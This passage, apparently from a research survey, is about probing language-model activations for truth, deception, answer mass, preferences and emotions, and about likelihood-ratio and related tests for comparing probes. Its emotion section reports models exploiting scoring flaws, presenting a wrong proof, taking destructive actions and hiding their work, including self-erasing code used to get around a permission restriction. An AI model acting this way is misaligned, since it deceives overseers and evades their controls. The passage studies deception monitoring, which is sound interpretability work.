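An answer in the wrong brackets is also unlikely, so the compliance test doesn't fully separate compliance from likelihood. But likelihood can't fully explain the results for the chat-format statement probe and the "Did you lie?" probe. Both scored 1.000 when likelihood opposed truth, but they scored 0.105 and 0.141, respectively, when compliance opposed truth.

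The training data explain some of these failures. In the chat-format version, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement follows the instruction and a false one breaks it. The two probes built from opposite instructions use true facts as the response to both. A true fact obeys the instruction to be honest and disobeys the one to be dishonest, so honesty and obedience again share a label and are perfectly aliased. (These two probes skip the last five tokens of each fact, so the tokens they use may end before it's clear whether the response obeys.) But the plain-statement probe had no instructions in its training data and still scored 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest a broader cause, that models may represent dishonesty as a kind of rule-breaking because companies train them to be honest.

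### A truth probe trained against its rivals

The new probe in the last row is trained on the same statements in chat format, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both the "Yes" and "No" replies, labeled only by whether they are factually correct. The model gave the instructed wrong answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the two replies, so the false reply in these examples was both the more likely one and the one that followed the instruction.

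The perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The probe's scores of 1.000 against persona belief and 0.976 with shared persona prompts are better evidence, because its training data contained no personas.

In tests of intermediate versions of the probe, the choice of token explained most of the improvement on the original prompts, and the crossed data explained the resistance to compliance. Reading the plain-statement probe at the marker that ends the model's turn, rather than at the last token of the statement, raised its AUC on the original prompts from 0.628 to 0.900 but its compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. Adding the forced wrong answers to the chat-format probe, with no new topics, raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975.

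Unnatural text alone can't explain the probes' failures. The shared persona prompts do produce unnatural text, because they attribute an assistant's answer to a flat-earther, which the model would not have done by itself. But von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the assistant prompt, which makes the false answer the unnatural one. The mean AUC across the ten probes then rose from 0.676 to 0.798, and the AUC of the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

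The three rival tests are narrow, each with between 200 and 400 examples built from very similar prompts, which may be why so many scores are exactly 0 or 1. The likelihood quiz also states the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply matches the prompt. Averages over the personas hide some weak results. On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 with shared persona prompts but scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

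The failures on compliance were also less general than the Llama results suggest. On Gemma 4 31B, only four of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three rival tests there, with scores of at least 0.990, and had an AUC of 1.000 on the original prompts, but it scored 0.171 with shared persona prompts. It must therefore track another rival that none of the three tests isolates. The probe may track the model's own reply to the question "Did you lie?", which a model playing a convinced flat-earther answers in character.

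None of these experiments changed the models' activations, so they don't show which concepts the models use.

### Deception probes and their training prompts

Natarajan and colleagues studied the probes built from instructions to be honest or dishonest in more detail. The researcher gives the model the same factual statement after each instruction and trains the probe to predict which instruction preceded it, hoping that the probe will track the model's intention to deceive. But the labels record only the instruction, and many different instructions could represent honesty or deception.

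To measure how much the choice of instruction pair matters, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, training facts, layer and tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The study compared only three layers, while its instructions ranged from white lies to forgery and included controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive. The layer would probably have explained more if the study had compared a wider range of layers.

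The usual prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Across ten deception datasets, the probe from this prompt had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative prompt, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice was based on the test results.

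The largest gain came on a dataset where models are pressured to contradict facts they know. The usual probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception has several forms and that organisations should choose a probe for the form that concerns them most. But the results could also mean that each probe detects whatever its own prompts have in common with a particular dataset. Other researchers have found that such probes flag innocent fiction and role-play, and the probes could also be tracking text style or the entropy of the model's predictions.

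### Correctness against the model's own answer probability

A model can reach the same answer through many texts. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's basin as the set of all texts that lead to it, and the basin's mass, m(a), as the total probability of those texts. If 70% of a model's solutions to a maths problem reach the answer 12, 20% reach 15 and 10% reach 18, the three masses are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

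The hypothesis is that these masses organise the directions that researchers find when they probe for correctness, safety or social bias in a model's answers. It has one part for activations before the answer and another for activations after it. At the last token of the question, some direction should track how concentrated the masses are, measured by

C = Σ m(a)²

This is the chance that two independent attempts give the same answer, which is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 in the example. At the last token of an answer, another direction, w, should rank the possible answers to a question by their mass. If h̄(a) is the average activation after answer a, then for any two answers with unequal mass

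log[m(a)/m(b)] · w·(h̄(a) − h̄(b)) > 0

The same w has to work for every question. Yu and colleagues tested both parts on four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Given two new questions, probes for concentration identified the more concentrated one 63 to 78% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so an ordinary correctness probe could be tracking either correctness or mass. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, always labelling the correct one as positive. The correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the aligned training set, and much less in the conflicting set. They then used each probe to pick answers to the same new questions, and compared the results with a baseline that picks the answer whose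 tokens have the highest average log-probability. On three multiple-choice datasets and all four models, the aligned probes did better than this baseline and the conflicting probes did worse.

Another training set contained only pairs of wrong answers to the same question, with the higher-mass answer in each pair labelled positive. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, probes trained on these pairs still picked the correct answer 70 to 83% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for the baseline. However, the baseline was at a disadvantage because it scored each answer without showing the model the other options, whereas the masses came from prompts that listed them all. Picking the answer with the most mass would have been a fairer comparison.

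The hypothesis also predicts that steering activations towards higher mass should help whichever answer already has more of it. Yu and colleagues took questions where the correct answer had more mass and averaged the difference in activations between correct and wrong answers. They then added this vector to Gemma-3-4B while it processed new questions. Although the vector was built to favour correct answers, it raised the log-probability of whichever answer started with more mass by a larger amount, even when that answer was wrong.

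These experiments separate answer mass from the dataset's answer key, but not from what the model represents as true. When a model puts most of its probability on a wrong answer to a science question, it usually represents that answer as true, so a probe for what the model represents as true would also favour it. The two accounts make different predictions when a model outputs something that it represents as false, for example because someone has told it to lie. Yu and colleagues did not test such cases.

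The steering result comes from one model with 4 billion parameters and no instruction training. The result is a change in log-probability rather than in the chosen answer, and the study reports no comparison with a random vector of the same length. Most of the other results come from multiple-choice questions, where the masses are easy to calculate from the probabilities of the answer letters.

The effect is smaller with freely written solutions. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per question from a 3-billion-parameter instruction-trained model and had each probe choose among them. The probe with aligned training chose a correct solution for 78.72% of 188 school maths problems, and the probe with conflicting training did so for 70.74%, a difference of 15 problems. It remains open whether larger models that reason at length would show the reversal seen in multiple-choice questions.

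### Preference against task description

If a model usually chooses maths problems, a probe can predict its preferences just by recognising maths problems. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a preference probe does more than this. They repeatedly offered a model pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose, and calculated the task scores that best explained its choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's score from the model's activations on that task alone. They call the probe's weight vector the "preference vector".

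On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. On tasks from a topic left out of training entirely, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

A second probe, trained to predict the same scores from the output of a separate text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, measured how much the task description could explain. The probes on the models' own activations did better, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training. An earlier report on this work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a correlation on new topics of 0.82 for the activation probe and 0.35 for a probe on a much smaller encoder. The later comparison is more convincing because the larger encoder can capture far more of a task's meaning.

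The stronger test keeps the task fixed and changes the persona. A probe that tracks only the task should give the same score under every persona. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and added a reply to each that carried out the request. With the ordinary assistant, the harmful conversations scored 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. With a persona that enjoys cruelty, they scored 1.15 higher.

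A persona prompt also changes the text, so the probe could be responding to the description of the conversation as a whole. The text encoder provides a check because it read the same conversations. Its probe scored harmful conversations 3.23 lower for the assistant and 1.01 lower for the cruel persona, so the difference shrank but didn't reverse. This is good evidence against a purely descriptive reading, but it depends on one setting, because the language model's probe reversed only in Gemma at the end of the model's reply. At the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at either position, the difference only shrank. Prompts can also reverse the encoder's scores, as happened for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie.

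Smaller changes to the prompt had similar effects. When the prompt described the model as adoring or hating cheese, changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. Another experiment compared two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed only in whether one sentence expressed fascination or boredom with a subject. The task on that subject had the largest gain in probe score among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so the probe can't be detecting the mention alone. However, a text encoder given the biography might also detect the change.

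A probe trained on the assistant also predicted the choices of other personas. The cruel persona's task scores had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but +0.243 with the probe's predictions. The probe therefore did better than if it had predicted the assistant's preferences for every persona, though it explained only about 6% of the variance. The earlier report gave a correlation of −0.16 for a persona of the same name, so this result seems to depend on details of the method, such as which token the probe reads.

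Steering gives the preference reading more support. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Over a range of strengths they chose after seeing the results, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. In the earlier report, steering with a probe from layer 31 had moved the choice by only about 17 percentage points. The later experiments steered at layer 23, after a search across layers found the strongest effects between layers 17 and 26. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen.

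Gilg and colleagues also considered whether the vector might represent obedience to the persona prompt rather than preference. If it did, strengthening it should push the cruel persona towards harmful tasks, whichever task's tokens they steered. But the persona chose the steered task even when that task was harmless. Steering also worked when the persona prompt appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation. These results are evidence against simple obedience, but the researchers accept that they haven't ruled out that steering a task's tokens makes the task more noticeable rather than more attractive. They also don't claim that the vector is unique, since several probes at right angles to one another predicted the model's preferences on familiar kinds of task.

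### Emotion against situational context

Researchers at Anthropic used stories about characters feeling particular emotions to find directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm. Steering along these "emotion vectors" changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic later applied the method to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that two explanations fit these results.

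The first hypothesis is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that influence its behaviour much as emotions influence people's. If so, desperation would make the model more willing to take extreme measures, and developers could reduce the danger by monitoring desperation and keeping the model calm. The second hypothesis is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because human writing describes such situations in emotional language, the emotion vectors would capture part of the situation but not what drives the behaviour. Steering with these vectors would then work only where emotion and situation are closely correlated.

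Peiris favours the second explanation. When the model failed repeatedly at a task, its desperation signal rose, then fell once the model found a way forward, even by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In one case, where the model was trying to prove something unprovable, desperation rose during the honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. The signals from the hope and satisfaction vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction with a wrong answer is easier to explain if the vectors track the situation of presenting finished work than if they track an emotion.

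This argument is weak, because people are also satisfied with wrong answers when they believe they have succeeded. Emotions depend on how a situation seems, so a model could also represent satisfaction when its answer is wrong.

The steering results are harder to interpret. Adding the desperation vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploit scoring flaws more often, but its writing showed no visible desperation. Subtracting the calm vector also increased exploitation, but the writing was agitated and full of capital letters. Peiris takes the composed cheating as evidence that desperation isn't the cause, but a functional emotion might affect actions without affecting style. In Mythos Preview, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions, while negative emotion vectors and a vector for a perfectionist personality reduced them. A shift towards a careful, risk-aware situation would explain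 why paranoia and perfectionism have the same effect. A defender of functional emotions can reply that different emotions cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Peiris objects that this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but the situational account is also hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which situations the model represents.

Peiris's proposed test runs the emotion probes on two cases in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it got around a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed both cases with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into many features without using labels) and a tool that describes activations in words. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but the system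 card gives no emotion readings. If the emotion readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors miss something important for safety. If the two change together, the emotional explanation remains plausible.

A flat reading would be more informative than an active one. It would show that monitoring emotions can miss concealment, but not what causes the scoring exploits or the destructive actions. An active reading would fit both explanations, since a situation can correlate with an emotion. Peiris therefore also suggests checking whether features for cheating activate before or after desperation rises, and accepts that finding the right description of the model's states would require interventions.

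A simpler check is to measure the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. For a feature related to risky code, the system card reports that the ten closest emotion vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.13. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.016, so the feature overlaps somewhat with emotion. But a single vector with a cosine similarity of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

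### Where probes survived their rivals

Most of the probes that failed were trained on data in which the rival had the same label as the named concept. In the truth and correctness studies, researchers changed which concept a probe tracked by changing only the training data. This also helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict, the new truth probe's performance and the inequality that Yu and colleagues propose. With shared persona prompts, where the persona's false answer was likelier than the true one, the truth probe had an AUC of at least 0.900 in all three models. It should have failed there if linear probes could read only answer mass. Under the inequality, a direction for answer mass exists, but a separate direction for truth could exist too. In their paper's subtitle, Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that researchers "are not probing or steering concepts".

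The new truth probe held up best, scoring at least 0.988 on all three rival tests in all three models. The earlier probe, trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt, was less consistent. With shared persona prompts, it scored 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955 in Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Against compliance, it scored 0.032, 0.989 and 0.355. Probes trained on the same data therefore tracked compliance almost perfectly in Llama 3.3 but hardly at all in Gemma 3, so researchers have to repeat these tests for each model.

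Preference explained the preference vector better than task description did, most clearly in Gemma, where the persona reversal and the steering results both support that explanation. But other concepts that researchers probe for may also explain it. Without any training on truth, the vector separated true from false statements in Gemma by 1.9 standard deviations, and a prompt to play a compulsive liar reversed the difference to −1.84. Steering along the vector also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so harmfulness and refusal, which are themselves competing explanations, may be involved too. The vector could represent a general sense of what is good or appropriate for the current character, of which preference and truth are both examples. Comparing it with a text encoder can't test this possibility, because that comparison shows only whether the task description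 is enough to explain the vector.

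## Does one probe carry information that its rival lacks?

To test whether one probe carries information that its rival lacks, a researcher can predict the model's behaviour from the rival's score, add the first probe's score, and measure how much the prediction improves. Examples on which the two labels disagree can show which concept a probe follows more closely, but not whether the rival probe is redundant. For example, if a model's answers depended partly on what it represents as true and partly on what the user told it to say, a truth probe and an obedience probe would both help to predict those answers.

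### The likelihood-ratio test

Let y be the behaviour, such as 1 if the model calls a statement true and 0 if it doesn't, and let s_A and s_B be the scores of the two probes on held-out prompts. The researcher fits two logistic regressions:

Smaller model: logit P(y = 1) = a + b·s_A

Larger model: logit P(y = 1) = a + b·s_A + c·s_B

Logit p is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The models are nested because setting c to zero turns the larger one into the smaller one. The smaller model is Platt scaling of probe A with the behaviour as its label, so correcting A's slope or intercept doesn't count as an improvement from adding B.

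The log-likelihood of a fitted model, ℓ, is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the behaviours that occurred. Write ℓ0 for the smaller model and ℓ1 for the larger one. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

2(ℓ1 − ℓ0) = 2n(L0 − L1)

where n is the number of items and L0 and L1 are the models' log-losses in nats. The statistic can't be negative, since the larger model can always set c to zero and do as well as the smaller one. If the true value of c is zero and n is large, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It then exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a larger value is evidence at the usual 5% level that B adds something.

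The mean of this distribution is 1, so as a rule of thumb, a useless predictor lowers −2ℓ by about 1 (*The null distribution of deviance*, 2026). With 1,000 items, a useless probe score would reduce the log-loss by about 0.0005 nats per item.

Suppose that the log-loss on 1,000 independent items is 0.400 nats with A alone, 0.520 with B alone and 0.392 with both. These invented numbers give the following results.

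| Comparison | Reduction in log-loss (nats) | Statistic | Gain in bits per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add B to A | 0.008 | 16 | 0.0115 |
| Add A to B | 0.128 | 256 | 0.185 |

Both additions are highly significant, but A adds 16 times as much to B as B adds to A. If the two behaviours are equally common, their entropy is 0.693 nats, so A alone provides 0.293 nats of information, B alone 0.173 and both together 0.301. About 95% of B's information is therefore already in A.

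The statistic grows with the number of items while the gain per item stays the same. With the same log-losses, adding B would give a statistic of 1.6 for 100 items, which is not significant, and 160 for 10,000. A report should therefore give the gain in bits as well as the p-value.

### Four possible outcomes

Running the test in both orders has four possible outcomes.

| Does B add to A? | Does A add to B? | Possible explanations |
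|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Each score has information that the other lacks, or both are noisy measures of one concept |
| No | Yes | A's score contains whatever B's score could contribute |
| Yes | No | B's score contains whatever A's score could contribute |
| No | No | The scores are nearly interchangeable, neither predicts the behaviour, or there are too few items |

If neither score adds to the other, checking how well each predicts the behaviour alone helps to explain why. If both do well alone, they are probably too similar to separate with these data. In a linear model, a correlation of r between the scores multiplies the standard error of c by 1/√(1 − r²). With r = 0.9, the researcher needs about five times as many items as with uncorrelated scores to measure c equally precisely. If the scores are perfectly correlated, no number of items is enough to separate them.

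Both scores can also seem useless when only their product matters. In Othello, for example, a disc's colour depends on both who owns it and whether the move number is odd or even. If all four combinations are equally common, neither property predicts colour alone, and using both without their product doesn't help. A researcher who suspects such an interaction can add both s_B and the product s_A·s_B. This adds two coefficients, which raises the 5% critical value to 5.99.

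Concept B can still matter to the behaviour even when probe B clearly adds no information that its rival lacks. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the same statistical test applies whether one variable confounds another, mediates its effect or competes with it as a predictor. Reversing the direction of causation between the two variables leaves all the correlations unchanged. In the ally and rival game, for example, a model might first represent the secret bit and then use it to work out the answer to report. A probe for that answer could make a probe for the bit redundant, even though the model needs the bit to work out the answer.

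### When the chi-squared distribution doesn't apply

The example assumed that the prompts were independent and that neither probe had been trained on them. A worthless probe can look informative if it is scored on its training prompts. A truth probe can memorise its training labels, so its scores on those prompts could reproduce the labels. If the model usually answers truthfully, these scores will help predict its answers, even if the activations came from a network with random weights.

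If there are too few prompts to set some aside, the researcher can use cross-fitting, which scores each part of the data with a probe trained on the rest. A different probe scores each part, so the researcher should check that the scores are on the same scale before combining them.

Repeated templates and facts cause a different problem, because the test assumes that prompts are independent. In the extreme case, the 1,000 items are 100 facts in ten wordings each, and the wording never affects the scores or the model's behaviour. The statistic of 16 is then ten times too large, and the correct value is 1.6, with a p-value of about 0.2. In less extreme cases, the researcher can resample whole facts or templates, refit both regressions each time and calculate confidence intervals for c and for the gain in log-loss.

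B can also appear to add information when the smaller model wrongly assumes that the log-odds of the behaviour rise linearly with s_A. If they level off at high scores, for example, a correlated s_B may improve the fit just by capturing that curvature. Adding s_A² or a more flexible function of s_A to both regressions helps to rule this out.

Using whole activation vectors as predictors causes a more serious problem. Suppose the researcher adds all 4,096 entries of an activation to the model with s_A and fits it to the 1,000 items without a penalty. The larger model can classify every item correctly and push its log-loss to zero, even if the vectors are random. The statistic is therefore 2 × 1,000 × 0.400 = 800. The usual reference would be a chi-squared distribution with 4,096 degrees of freedom, whose mean is 4,096. Since 800 is far below that, the test could never show that the activations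 add information, even if they completely determined the behaviour.

With fewer predictors, the error is in the opposite direction. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) studies the case where the number of predictors is a fixed fraction of the number of items, between 0 and ½. The statistic for a single coefficient then follows a chi-squared distribution multiplied by a constant greater than 1, so the standard test gives too many false positives. The upper limit of ½ matches the earlier result about how many labellings a linear probe can fit.

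A probe trained on separate data avoids these problems by reducing each activation to one score. The regression then has only two or three coefficients, however many dimensions the activation has.

### Why not test the difference in AUC?

A researcher could instead compute the AUC of both regressions and apply DeLong's test to the difference. *Inference for the difference in the area under the ROC curve* (2017) describes a common routine of this kind in medicine, in which researchers test whether a new biomarker is associated with the outcome, test whether it raises the AUC, and then calculate a confidence interval for the increase.

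Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, proved that the first two steps test the same hypothesis. Let R₁ be the true probability of the behaviour given both scores and R₀ the true probability given s_A alone. Ranking items by R₁ gives the best possible trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, so R₀ can't do better at any threshold. If the two AUCs are equal, the trade-offs must be the same everywhere, which implies that R₁ and R₀ have the same distribution and the same variance. But R₀ is the average of R₁ over items with the same s_A, and so

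Var(R₁) − Var(R₀) = E[(R₁ − R₀)²]

If the variances are equal, the right-hand side is zero and R₁ equals R₀ for practically every item, so B adds nothing. If B adds any information, the true AUC must rise, though perhaps only slightly.

The tests can still give different results. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) warns against using DeLong's test when a researcher fits and tests the models on the same data. If B is useless, the estimate of c will be close to zero and the two models will rank the items almost identically. Most of the remaining difference in AUC comes from errors in the fitted coefficients. DeLong's test doesn't account for those errors, and it wrongly assumes that the difference follows a normal distribution.

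Pepe and colleagues measured the consequences with simulated data. The baseline predictor had an AUC of 0.7, and the new one was either useless or moderately informative. Tests at the 5% level on 100 positive and 900 negative cases gave these results.

| Test | False positives with a useless predictor | Detection of an informative predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Added coefficient (Wald test) | 5.1% | 90.8% |
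| DeLong's test | 0.2% | 28.0% |
| Bootstrap of the AUC difference, refitting both models | 1.4% | 66.6% |

The Wald test divides the estimate of c by its standard error and usually agrees with the likelihood-ratio test in large samples. It becomes unreliable if the scores almost perfectly separate the two behaviours, because the estimate and its standard error both become very large.

Among 284 patients with suspected kidney artery disease, adding a blood marker raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. When Pepe and colleagues added random noise to the marker, its coefficient was still significant (p = 0.009), but DeLong's test was not (p = 0.12). A researcher relying on DeLong's test would have discarded a useful predictor. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* adds that requiring both tests to be significant makes real improvements harder to detect.

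DeLong's test is valid, however, when the researcher fits both regressions on one dataset, freezes them and compares them on another. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that this holds even for nested models. The conclusion is then about the two fitted models. Even if B has some information, the larger model may rank new items no better because its estimate of c is poor. Pepe and colleagues also see a case for this approach when the shape of the regression may be wrong. DeLong's test is also suitable for comparing the AUCs of probes A and B directly, since neither score comes from a regression fitted to the test items.

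The increase in AUC is still worth estimating, but it can be tiny even when a predictor clearly adds information. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that this is especially likely when the AUC is already high, as it often is for probes. An interval for the gain in bits makes such improvements easier to see.

### Comparing models that are not nested

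The regression with only s_A and the regression with only s_B are not nested, since neither contains the other. Vuong's test compares them by their log-losses on each item. Let

d_i = log p_A(y_i) − log p_B(y_i)

where p_A(y_i) and p_B(y_i) are the probabilities that the two regressions give to the behaviour on item i. The statistic is

z = √n · d̄ / SD(d)

where d̄ is the mean difference and SD(d) its standard deviation across items. A large positive value favours A and a large negative value favours B. In the invented example, d̄ is 0.520 − 0.400 = 0.120 nats. If SD(d) is 0.6, z is 6.3, and A's model is clearly better.

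Liao and Shi (2020) describe the conclusion as one model being closer to the truth than the other, and warn that the test may be invalid when the models overlap. The two regressions here overlap because both make the same constant prediction if neither score is informative. In that case, the differences d_i shrink towards zero, and z may not follow a normal distribution. *Non Degenerate Vuong Test* finds that both the one-step and two-step versions of the classical test can have badly wrong error rates in finite samples, and proposes a correction that works whether or not the models overlap. For probes, it may be simpler to fit both regressions on one set of prompts and use a group bootstrap to compare their log-losses on another.

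Comparing A with B also can't show whether they complement each other. If both have a log-loss of 0.450, Vuong's test would find no difference, whether the regression with both scores had a log-loss of 0.449 or 0.350. In the first case the scores are interchangeable, and in the second each adds a lot to the other. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by comparing the combined model with each of the simpler models nested in it. They therefore need Vuong's test only to learn which score predicts better by itself.

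### Measurement error can make a useless rival look informative

Even with independent items and a correctly specified model, probe B can pass the test when only concept A matters. Probe A measures its concept with some error, so s_A doesn't account for all of the concept's influence on the behaviour. If s_B is correlated with concept A, it can account for some of the rest.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied this problem in the social sciences, where researchers often claim that one measure adds information to another. They found very high false positive rates, in some cases approaching 100%. The rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures.

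A linear case shows why. Let A be the true value of the concept, and suppose that the behaviour depends only on A, with which it has a correlation of β. The reliability of s_A, written λ, is the share of its variance that comes from A rather than from error. Let r be the correlation between s_B and A. If the errors in s_A are independent of everything else and all variables are standardised, regressing the behaviour on both scores gives s_B the coefficient

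c = β·r(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

With β = 1, λ = 0.7 and r = 0.6, this is 0.18/0.748, or about 0.24, although the correct value is zero. The coefficient for s_A is about 0.72.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because c stays the same while its standard error shrinks. With a more realistic β of 0.5, c is 0.12, and a test at the 5% level would wrongly find that B adds information about 21% of the time with 100 items and 95% of the time with 1,000. Even if λ were 0.95, the false positive rate with 1,000 items would be about 10%. With λ = 0.7, the spurious gain is about 0.0066 nats per item, close to the 0.008 nats that B added in the invented example. The highly significant statistic of 16 in that example could therefore come entirely from errors in probe A.

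Measurement error also explains why the test can succeed in both orders when there is only one concept. Suppose two truth probes each have a reliability of 0.7 and their errors are independent. If the behaviour depends only on truth and β is 1, each probe gets a standardised coefficient of 0.49, because the average of two noisy measures tracks truth better than either one alone. Errors in s_B can instead hide a real contribution from B, so a noisy probe is at a disadvantage against a reliable one.

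### Correcting for unreliable probes

The first step is to estimate each probe's reliability. A researcher can train two versions of the probe on separate halves of the training data and correlate their scores on new prompts. The halves should use different templates. Splitting the texts within a single framing would have made Noël's evaluation-awareness probe look almost perfectly reliable, although its direction varied greatly between framings.

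In the linear case, a simple calculation then shows whether error in A could explain B's contribution. The correction for unreliability brings c to zero at

λ* = corr(y, s_A) · corr(s_A, s_B) / corr(y, s_B)

In the example with β = 0.5, the three correlations are 0.418, 0.502 and 0.300, so λ* is 0.70. If A's estimated reliability is no higher than λ*, error in A is enough to explain B's apparent contribution. If it is clearly higher, B probably adds something. The formula is only approximate for a yes-or-no behaviour.

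Averaging several versions of a probe, each trained with different templates, reduces measurement error. If five versions each have a reliability of 0.7 and independent errors, their average has a reliability of 0.92. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each concept as an unobserved variable that influences several measurements. These models estimate the error from how well the measurements agree. The versions of a probe could serve as the measurements, but they all read the same activations, so their errors may be correlated. The simplest structural models would then overestimate their reliability.

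*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of model capabilities, illustrates another approach. It tested whether models released after September 2024 solve more hard programming problems than their general ability would predict. The researchers estimated each model's ability from easy and medium problems only, held that estimate fixed, and then added a term for release date, much as a researcher would add B to A. They separately measured the bias caused by using an estimate of ability. Among models of equal estimated ability, newer ones had an advantage of about 0.40 in log-odds on hard problems, enough to raise the success rate from roughly 18% to 25%.

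Crossed data can remove the problem, because c is zero if r is zero, however unreliable s_A may be. But r is the correlation between concept A and probe B's score, and crossing the labels doesn't guarantee that this correlation is zero. If the model's directions for the two concepts overlap, as Lu's results suggested for correctness and self-judgement, probe B may still respond to concept A. The researcher should check r in the crossed data before relying on the test.

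### Conditional probing

The same idea applies to whole representations. Researchers often subtract the performance of a baseline, such as a text encoder, from that of a probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, argue that this can hide what a representation contributes. Suppose a representation identifies a word's part of speech only when the word is used in a less common way, such as "run" as a noun. This representation would do worse overall than a baseline that always gives each word its most common part of speech, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

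Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline B and the representation R joined into a longer vector, and another on B with zeros in place of R. The difference in their held-out performance measures what R adds. If performance is log-loss, the difference estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

where V is the allowed family of probes and H_V is the lowest expected log-loss that any probe in the family can reach with the given inputs. This is a conditional version of predictive V-information, the measure of usable information introduced earlier. The likelihood-ratio example is a special case in which both inputs are single scores, so 0.0115 bits is an estimate of the usable information that B's score adds to A's, though slightly optimistic because the regressions were fitted and scored on the same items.

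Hewitt and colleagues tested how much information ELMo's layers add to its input word vectors. The table gives the results, in bits, for parts of speech and for the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on.

| Property | Subtracting the baseline, layer 1 | Subtracting the baseline, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
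| Grammatical relations | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

For parts of speech, conditioning halves the gap between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage therefore came from losing information that was already in the word vectors. This supports Hewitt and Liang's earlier suggestion that words are harder to identify from the second layer. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, information about parts of speech appeared to decline in the upper layers when measured by subtraction, but conditional probing showed that the part of it missing from the word vectors persisted.

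These differences are small, and the estimates contain errors of a similar size. In theory, the conditional result can't be lower than the subtraction result, because a probe given both inputs can always ignore the baseline. But for sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the conditional result was 0.17 bits and the subtraction result was 0.18.

The choice of baseline can also change where information seems to be. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models*, conditioned each layer on the one before it rather than on the input word vectors. For words used as their most common part of speech, layer 10 of English BERT added the most information to the input word vectors, while layer 1 added the most to the layer before it. The order in which information about different properties emerged was not consistent across seven BERT models for different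 languages.

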